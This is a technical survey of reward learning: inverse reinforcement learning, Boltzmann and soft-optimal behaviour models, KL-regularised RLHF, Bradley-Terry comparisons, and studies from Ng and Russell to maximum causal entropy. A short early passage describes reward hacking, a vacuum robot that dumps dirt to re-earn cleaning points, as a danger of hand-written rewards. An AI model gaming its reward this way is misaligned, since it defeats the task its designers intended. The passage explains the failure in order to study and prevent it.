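# Recovering Reward Functions from Human Preferences and Observed Behaviour

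## Rewards, policies, demonstrations and comparisons

In machine learning, reward learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour or preferences and expressing it as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function that a programmer has written and searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) set out this problem. Preference-based reward learning starts with judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. It underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adjusting language models to what people like.

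Some tasks have a predefined reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Most tasks have no such predefined reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked what reward, computed only from a robot's sensor readings, would teach it to clean a table or scramble an egg. In driving, the difficulty is weighing familiar factors against each other. Abbeel and Ng (2017), in their encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list speed, following distance, lane preference, frequency of lane changes and distance from the curb. Hardly any driver can say how many metres of following distance are worth one lane change, so engineers often adjust the weights by hand until the resulting behaviour looks right.

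A reward formula that is nearly right can still produce behaviour that defeats its purpose. If a vacuum robot earns a point each time it cleans up dirt, it can earn the most points by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of failure, called reward hacking, as the main danger of writing rewards by hand.

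Researchers therefore use data such as demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task, and comparisons, which are judgements that one trajectory, segment or response is better than another. Comparisons can be used for some tasks that people cannot demonstrate. For example, a person may be unable to steer a many-jointed robot with a non-human body through a backflip, but can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Demonstrations are sometimes available in enormous numbers without extra effort. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

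How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on its use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes copying a demonstrator's skill from finding out what the demonstrator wanted. For copying, a wrong reward is good enough if it leads to the right behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) note in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but that it performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by that reward. Economists usually need more than this. Rawat and Rust cite a study of the Danish car market that estimated consumers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars. The study then used those preferences to compute what people would do under taxes Denmark had never tried, which would not have been possible with a rule that only reproduced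 past purchases.

### States, returns and advantages

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent (whoever or whatever acts) is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves the agent to a next state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The reward function $r(s,a,s')$ gives a number for the step. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

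A language model is a policy in this sense. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many RLHF methods simplify this by treating the whole response as one action, with the prompt as the state.

A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a segment is any consecutive part of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

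$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In tasks that always end it can equal 1, so that timing makes no difference.

Other quantities follow from the return. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that an agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy recommends, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

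$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

An advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. The star in $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ marks them as belonging to an optimal policy, one that does as well as possible from every state. $A^*$ is never above zero, because no action can do better than an optimal policy.

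### The two-step example

A small numerical example illustrates these ideas. From the starting state $s_0$, action L leads to state $s_1$ and action R leads to state $s_2$. In both $s_1$ and $s_2$, the only action is "finish", which ends the run. The reward is 1 for finishing in $s_1$ and 0 for every other step, with no discounting.

The L trajectory therefore has return 1 and the R trajectory has return 0, so $Q(s_0,\mathrm{L})=1$ and $Q(s_0,\mathrm{R})=0$ under every policy. The advantages, however, depend on the policy. If the agent chooses L and R with equal probability at $s_0$, the value of $s_0$ is 0.5 and the advantages of L and R are 0.5 and −0.5. If it always takes L, the value is 1 and the advantages are 0 and −1.

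### How a reward turns into behaviour

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer needs an assumption about how the reward produced that behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model and find that most of the inverse reinforcement learning literature uses one of three such models.

Under **strict optimality**, the agent always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed their problem this way, as extracting a reward from optimal behaviour. The assumption is simple, but in the two-step example it gives R a probability of zero, so a single mistaken R in the recordings contradicts the hypothesis that L has the higher payoff. It also loses information about the size of payoffs, since a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 1,000 in $s_1$ lead to identical behaviour.

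**Boltzmann rationality.** The agent makes mistakes, but expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Its policy is a softmax, meaning exponentials rescaled to sum to one, over the optimal advantages:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(A^*(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(A^*(s,a')/\beta\big)}.$$

Using $Q^*$ in place of $A^*$ gives the same probabilities, because $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action in the state and cancels. The number $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. When it is near zero the agent almost always acts optimally, and as it grows the agent approaches choosing at random. (Notation varies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write β for the reciprocal of this number, and Rawat and Rust use the letter for the discount factor.) With $\beta=1$ the agent in the example takes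 L with probability $e^0/(e^0+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. The probability is 0.881 with $\beta=0.5$ and 0.622 with $\beta=2$.

**Soft optimality.** Here randomness is part of what the agent maximises. The objective adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \beta\,H_\pi(s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad H_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

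The best policy is again a softmax, but over "soft" values that include the entropy bonuses still to come:

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta\big).$$

Taking logarithms of the second formula gives $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a)-V(s)$, so the log-probability of an action, times β, is its soft advantage. A great deal of later work uses this identity because it lets an observer compute advantages directly from a policy.

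In the two-step example with $\beta=1$, the soft value of $s_0$ is $\log(e+1)=1.313$ and the probability of L is again 0.731. This mixture maximises the sum of expected reward and entropy. It scores $0.731+0.582=1.313$, compared with $1+0=1$ for always taking L and $0.5+0.693=1.193$ for choosing each action with equal probability.

Boltzmann rationality and soft optimality agree here only because no choices remain after the first one. Suppose $s_2$ offered three ways to finish, each with reward 0. A Boltzmann-rational agent would still take L with probability 0.731, since the optimal advantages have not changed. But for a soft-optimal agent, being able to randomise in $s_2$ is worth $\log 3 = 1.099$, slightly more than the reward in $s_1$, so the probability of L falls to 0.475. An observer who assumed the wrong model would infer the wrong rewards from such an agent's behaviour.

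Skalse and Abate suggest that people might behave this way because they make mistakes and prefer plans that still work when they do. For example, a traveller might choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections. Rawat and Rust are sceptical that people care about entropy as such. In the economic version of the model, people choose without randomness, but each choice depends on passing tastes that the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer sees exactly the soft-optimal probabilities. The formula can therefore describe people's behaviour well even if it doesn't describe their motives.

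None of the three models fits people exactly. Skalse and Abate point to measurable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions. Most work also assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption to study people who are still learning.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train a language model rarely want it to be as random as possible. They want it to earn more reward without drifting far from a model that already writes good prose. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options is

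$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it. For a prompt $x$ and a whole response $y$, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

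where the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as protection against an imperfect reward: without it, the policy may find and exploit the places where the reward is wrong. The solution reweights the reference policy, with $\pi(y\mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

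With a uniform reference policy, the probability of L in the two-step example is again 0.731. With a reference policy that takes L 20% of the time, the same reward raises that probability only to 0.405. A trained policy's behaviour therefore depends on its reference policy as well as its reward, so an observer who wants to recover the reward has to divide the trained policy's probabilities by the reference policy's. The log-ratio reward is β times the log of that quotient.

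When every state has the same number of actions, penalising KL divergence from a uniform policy is the same as rewarding entropy, apart from a constant. The two forms can produce different policies if the number of actions varies between states. In the version with three idle ways to finish in $s_2$, the KL form with a uniform reference gives no bonus for the extra options, so the probability of L returns to 0.731.

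### From scores to comparisons

Comparisons need a behavioural model too, this time for the judge. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If A and B have scores $u_A$ and $u_B$, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A}+e^{u_B}} = \sigma(u_A-u_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues scored a video clip by summing the rewards along it, and compared the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

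The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves it unchanged, because $\sigma((u_A+c)-(u_B+c)) = \sigma(u_A-u_B)$. So no number of comparisons can distinguish a judge whose scores are 1 and 0 from one whose scores are 101 and 100. For language models, the constant can even differ between prompts, because judges compare responses to the same prompt. When judges compare segments of longer behaviour, a constant added to the reward of every *step* cancels only if the two segments have the same number of steps. Christiano and colleagues set the constant by normalising their learned rewards to average zero.

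In the two-step example, the trajectories score 1 and 0, so a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the L trajectory with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$, which is also the soft-optimal agent's probability of taking L. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both comparisons and demonstrations as noisy choices from a menu, in which the chance of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward. A judge chooses between the two trajectories shown, while a demonstrator chooses among all the trajectories he or she could have produced. The probabilities match in the two-step example because the two menus are the same. When $s_2$ has its three idle endings, the demonstrator chooses among four trajectories and takes L with probability 0.475, but a judge who compares the L trajectory with any one of the others still prefers it with probability 0.731. Jeon and colleagues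 warn that the assumption about the demonstrator's menu is riskier, since nobody observes that menu and the researcher may guess it wrong.

Suppose that an observer watches the original two-step example for a very long time, knows that β is 1, and sees L in 73.1% of runs. The log of the odds is 1, so L must be worth 1 more than R. This is consistent with payoffs of 1 and 0 for finishing, with payoffs of 6 and 5, and with a reward of 1 for taking action L and nothing for finishing (an example of potential shaping). Which of these rewards does a given method return, and why? How far could other data, such as comparisons of single steps or behaviour in a different environment, narrow the choice, and how much ambiguity would always remain (the problem of partial identifiability)? If the difference of 1 can already be calculated from the policy's probabilities, is it necessary to train a separate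 reward model to find it?

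## Inferring a reward from an observed policy, 1998–2007

Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it, an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment. In control theory, Kalman had posed the inverse problem for optimal controllers in 1964 and solved it for systems with one input, according to a McGill University lecture (2024). Economists also had their own version, and Russell cited two economists, Rust and Sargent.

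The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the reason Ng and Russell gave in 2000 for inferring the reward rather than copying the policy: the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. In chess, for example, the scoring rules fit in one line, while a policy has to cover every position. A reward can also remain valid when the environment changes. Suppose the two-step example is changed so that L leads to $s_2$ and R leads to $s_1$. An agent that copied the policy still takes L and receives no reward, while one that inferred the reward of 1 for finishing in $s_1$ switches to R.

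This argument depends on the task and on finding the right reward. McGill University's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences* advises copying the policy when it is simpler than the reward. A learner that inferred a reward of 1 for taking L, which explains the original behaviour equally well, would keep taking L after the rewiring.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

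*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from the most favourable case, in which there are finitely many states, the policy is optimal, and the observer knows the whole policy and the transition probabilities. The reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. Let $a_1$ denote the action the policy takes in each state, whichever action that is. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of each next state after action $a$, and let $R$ and $V$ be the vectors of rewards and values.

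The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

The policy is optimal exactly when no single switch to another action would improve it. The reward $R(s)$ is the same whichever action the agent takes in $s$, so it cancels from the comparison and only the next states matter: $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ in every state, for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

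$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every } a\neq a_1.$$

Everything in this condition except $R$ is known, so it is a list of linear inequalities in $R$, one for each state and each alternative action. Finding the best policy for a given reward requires a maximisation in every state, but the inverse problem does not, because the observer already knows which action is best in each state.

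Too many rewards satisfy the condition. Setting $R=0$ turns every inequality into $0\ge 0$, so the zero reward satisfies it for any policy in any environment. Any constant reward does too, because the agent cannot do better by acting differently. Doubling a reward that satisfies the condition, or adding two such rewards together, produces another that satisfies it.

In the two-step example, only $s_0$ offers a choice. If the observed policy always takes L, the condition reduces to $R(s_1)\ge R(s_2)$, and the reward in $s_0$ can be anything. Payoffs of 1 and 0 satisfy the inequality, but so do any two equal payoffs, including 0 and 0.

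### Picking one reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding preferences of their own about what a good explanation looks like. They looked for the reward under which a deviation from the observed policy costs the most, measured by the gap between the observed action and the best alternative, summed over states. They also preferred rewards that are zero in most places. The resulting problem is

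$$\max_R\;\sum_s\Big[Q(s,a_1)-\max_{a\neq a_1}Q(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

subject to the inequalities above and a cap $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. As a Brown University (2024) lecture points out, the cap is needed because rewards would otherwise be unbounded: doubling a reward doubles the gap. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight on sparsity. With a few auxiliary variables this becomes a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

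With a cap of 1 and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the program's solution for the two-step example is 1 in $s_1$, −1 in $s_2$ and 0 in $s_0$. The true payoffs were 1 and 0, so the solution ranks the two states correctly, but the cap sets the size of the difference. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the sparsity penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is zero everywhere.

Ng and Russell's second algorithm handles large or continuous state spaces, which have too many states to write an inequality for each one. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and checks the inequalities only at sampled states. Because there may be no weighted sum that satisfies all of them, it penalises violations instead of forbidding them. The third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. It estimates the values of policies by simulation and searches for weights under which the demonstrator's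 policy has a higher value than the other policies found so far. The Brown lecture calls this version impractical but an important first step.

The tests were small. In one, an agent crosses a 5×5 grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Another used the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Shaz-5 obtained a reward close to the true one for the grid in a public re-implementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. That is encouraging, but the grid suits the method well because its true reward is in a single square, and a sparsity penalty favours rewards of that kind.

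### Matching an expert without finding the reward

Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng did not try to identify the true reward. They assumed a reward of the form $R(s)=w\cdot\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi(s)$ is a list of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, and $w$ is an unknown list of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 during a collision and another might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane.

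The expected return of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\, w\cdot\varphi(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\varphi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which measure how much of each feature it accumulates, with later steps counting for less. Two policies with the same feature expectations have equal returns under every $w$. If their feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every permitted $w$, including the expert's real one. A learner can therefore match the expert's return on an unknown reward by matching the expert's feature expectations.

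The algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ by averaging over the demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t\le\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\varphi$, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

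Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses to separate two groups of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies tried so far. A simpler variant replaces this calculation with a geometric projection.

When the loop stops, at least one of the policies it has produced is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the expert on the true reward. The algorithm does not identify which one, so a person has to look through them. The alternative is to choose one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

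With one feature for being in $s_1$ and one for being in $s_2$, an expert in the two-step example who always takes L has feature expectations $\mu_E=(1,0)$. If the loop starts with the policy that always takes R, whose feature expectations are $(0,1)$, the weights that best separate the two are 0.707 and −0.707. The best policy for those weights always takes L, which matches the expert exactly, so the loop stops. The weights differ from the true payoffs of 1 and 0, but the guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations. Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, later observed that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms before theirs recovered only the expert's policy.

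The theory also limits how much work the loop needs. The number of rounds is at most of order $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is enough to watch

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Neither number grows with the number of states. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the loss in performance is proportional to the largest error. The second bound is very cautious, though. With 10 features, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ (a tenth of the largest possible return) and 95% confidence, it asks for about 12,000 demonstrations.

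In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Abbeel and Ng built 128-by-128 grids, divided each into 64 regions and gave about a tenth of the regions a positive reward. With one feature per region, their method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action in states it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more. This is the strongest evidence from these years that rewards are compact, although the experimenters had designed the reward to be compact.

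### The driving simulation

The second experiment had no reward function. One of the researchers drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes. The car's speed was fixed at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Because the car could not slow down, the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane (or which side of the road it had left) and its distance from the nearest car in the same lane. The researcher demonstrated five driving styles, some deliberately bad, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. A person then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

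| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | 0.108 |
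| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | 0.009 |

The learned policies reproduced each style, and most of the weights make sense, with collisions weighted negatively for the drivers who avoided them and positively for those who sought them. The policies matched the drivers' lane use less closely. The nasty demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy. In the last row, the driver was indifferent to other cars, yet collisions received a small positive weight. Reading the weights as the driver's preferences would therefore suggest a slight preference for crashing. Abbeel and Ng could not score the policies against a true reward because nobody had specified one, and they note that their theory gives no guarantees about the weights.

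Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed the idea of a margin further in 2006. According to a University of Toronto lecture, their method compares the expert with the best competing policy and adds a term for how similar the two are. The lecture also reproduces a comparison of methods for predicting taxi drivers' routes. Their method matched 75.3% of the actual routes on average, against 72.4% for a simple rule based on expected travel time and 77.3% for a model based on Ramachandran and Amir's work.

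### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir objected to returning a single reward function, arguing that a typical data set has too little information to identify one. In their example, an agent keeps circulating among a few states, any one of which could be the attraction. Their method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour, and updates it to a posterior using Bayes' rule.

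The update needs a probability for each observed action under each candidate reward. For this they used Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes can happen. (Their parameter α is the reciprocal of β.) For observed pairs of states and actions $(s_i,a_i)$, the posterior is

$$P(R\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i\frac{\exp\!\big(Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)/\beta\big)}{\sum_a\exp\!\big(Q^*(s_i,a;R)/\beta\big)}.$$

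In the two-step example with $\beta=1$, an observer initially considers it equally likely that the payoff in $s_1$ exceeds the payoff in $s_2$ by 1, 0 or −1. The observer then sees ten runs, seven with L and three with R. Under strict optimality, only a tie could explain this mixture. With $\beta=1$, the three choices of R count as evidence but don't rule out any of the differences, and the posterior probabilities are 68% for a difference of 1, 31% for a tie and 1% for a difference of −1.

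More data would sharpen the estimate of the difference between the payoffs, but it would not change the relative odds that the prior gave to rewards with the same difference (payoffs of 1 and 0, or of 6 and 5, for example).

The prior therefore helps to choose among rewards that explain the observed behaviour, as margins and sparsity did in earlier methods. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's program is a special case: when the policy is optimal and fully known, its answer is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. The sparsity penalty thus amounts to assuming that most states have negligible rewards, and an observer with relevant background knowledge can replace this assumption with a better one. In adventure games, neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, and a prior that included this correlation gave more accurate results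 than generic priors.

A learner must choose a policy even though the posterior may contain many conflicting rewards. For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the rewards, so the policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The learner can therefore compute the mean reward and solve one ordinary decision problem. In the ten-run example, the mean difference is about 0.67, so the learner takes L every time and does better than the demonstrator.

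The posterior mean is harder to compute, so Ramachandran and Amir used a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each step proposes a small change to the current reward and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Evaluating a proposal requires the optimal Q-function for the new reward, so their algorithm keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when it is no longer optimal.

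They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They deliberately used two imperfect demonstrators, one that had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and led to better policies. The comparison is a little unfair to the older algorithm, which assumes an optimal demonstrator, but real demonstrators are rarely optimal. The computation required was a larger obstacle, and Bayesian methods of this kind remained largely confined to small problems with a finite number of states.

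### Arbitrary choices and imperfect experts

By 2007, researchers could find a reward that fitted an observed policy, but they had no principled way to choose among all the rewards that did. In the two-step example, Ng and Russell's program gives payoffs of 1 and −1 because it caps the size of the rewards, while Abbeel and Ng's gives 0.707 and −0.707 because it limits the length of $w$. Bayesian methods need a prior, and that choice has to be justified too. Rawat and Rust explain that some such restriction is unavoidable because a policy's probabilities determine only differences between Q-values, and there are more unknown rewards than differences. Researchers did not work out the exact limits on what a policy reveals about its reward until the 2020s.

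Margin methods also had difficulty with experts who make mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-step example takes L in 73.1% of runs. Ng and Russell's condition then forces the two payoffs to be equal, since a policy that uses both actions can be optimal only if both actions are equally good. If the observer treats the R runs as noise and enters the policy as "always L", the program returns 1 and −1, whether the demonstrator took L in 51% of runs or in all of them.

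If Abbeel and Ng's loop happens to start with the policy that always takes L, the first reward it finds favours $s_2$, the worse state, because the demonstrator differs from that policy only by visiting $s_2$ more often. The next policy always takes R. No weights then separate the demonstrator from the two policies, so the loop stops. Mixing the policies to match the demonstrator gives L 73.1% of the time, which reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. The performance guarantee still holds, but the only reward the loop has found favours the worse state.

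Ramachandran and Amir had shown that a model of noisy choice could handle such mistakes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) combined this kind of model with feature matching. They used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among the many ways of behaving that match the same features.

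## Recovering rewards from randomised policies, 2008–2021

Ziebart and colleagues looked for a probability distribution over whole trajectories instead of a single optimal policy. They chose the highest-entropy distribution that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals, because it makes one trajectory more probable than another only as far as that match requires.

When every action has a predictable outcome, this distribution has a simple form. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, and let $\theta$ be a list of weights. With rewards measured in units of β,

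$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau')).$$

The weights are multipliers that enforce the matching, but they can also define a reward, with $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$ as the trajectory's return. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely.

Finding the highest-entropy distribution turns out to be the same problem as finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most likely. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

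$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f],$$

where $\tilde f$ is the demonstrator's average feature totals and the second term is the model's. If taxi drivers use motorways more than the model does, the weight on motorways goes up. The likelihood has no false peaks, so small steps along the gradient lead to the best weights.

In the two-step example, with one feature for $s_1$ and one for $s_2$, weights of zero give L a probability of 0.5, so the first gradient is 0.231 for $s_1$ and −0.231 for $s_2$. The weights converge to 0.5 and −0.5, where the model's probability of L matches the demonstrator's 73.1%. The difference between the weights is 1, which is correct, and this time it comes from the data rather than from a cap on the rewards. If the demonstrator took L in 51% of runs, the difference would be only 0.04. If the demonstrator always took L, the difference would grow towards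 infinity, so the method still needs a limit on the weights in that case.

Large problems have too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the end, summing the exponentiated returns of all the ways to continue from each state. The ratios of these sums give the action probabilities. A forward pass then computes how often the model visits each state, which is enough to compute the gradient.

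### The taxi study

Ziebart's team tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They represented the road network as over 300,000 states, each a road segment, with 900,000 transitions between them. The 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. The team discarded roughly 30% of about 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the remaining 7,403 trips. They gave each model the start and end of a trip and had it predict the route.

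| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Routes matched over at least 90% of their distance | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected travel time, no learning | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

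The maximum entropy model was significantly better on every measure, though it beat the Boltzmann-rational model's highest-reward route by only about one percentage point of distance. It predicted an average of 78.79% of a route's distance correctly, and got 90% or more of the route right in just over half of the trips. Rawat and Rust therefore overstate the result when they describe it as correct predictions for nearly 80% of paths. The study measures only how well the weights predict driving. The weights could not be checked against the drivers' real preferences, which nobody knew.

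The gap in log-probability is more informative, and it arises because the two models divide probability differently. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses between two roads at A, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. (The same difference lowered the probability of L from 0.731 to 0.475 when $s_2$ had three idle endings.) Ziebart's team regard the Boltzmann-rational split as a defect because it can make the best route less likely than a worse one with fewer forks. The taxi data support the maximum entropy model on this point, at least for Pittsburgh, though a sceptic could object that a road doesn't become more attractive because it later splits into two near-copies.

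### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The 2008 formula works less well when outcomes are random. Ziebart's team multiplied each trajectory's exponentiated return by the probability of the chance events along it, assuming that randomness had little effect on behaviour. Suppose that action L always yields a reward of 1, while action R yields 2 or 0 with equal probability, so both have the same expected reward. The formula gives L a weight of $e\approx2.718$ and R a weight of $\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac12e^0\approx4.195$, so it predicts R in 61% of runs. Exponentiating before averaging gives the higher reward too much weight, so the modelled agent seeks risk.

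This bias also distorts the inferred reward. A soft-optimal agent is indifferent here and chooses each action half the time. An observer who knew the payoffs of 1 and 0 and applied the 2008 formula to that behaviour would conclude that the gamble's good outcome was worth 1.49 instead of 2.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the difficulty to timing. An agent learns how the coin landed only after it has acted, so future states cannot influence earlier actions. They replaced the entropy of the trajectory with causal entropy, the sum of the entropies of each action given only what the agent has seen up to that point:

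$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\sum_t H(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}).$$

Randomness in the environment no longer counts towards the total. Maximising causal entropy while matching the features gives the soft-optimal policy, in which the agent averages over chance before exponentiating, so the coin flip is worth exactly 1. The gradient is still the demonstrator's features minus the model's. Ziebart and colleagues also proved that, among all predictors that see states only as they occur, the soft-optimal policy has the smallest worst-case log loss over the behaviours that match the features.

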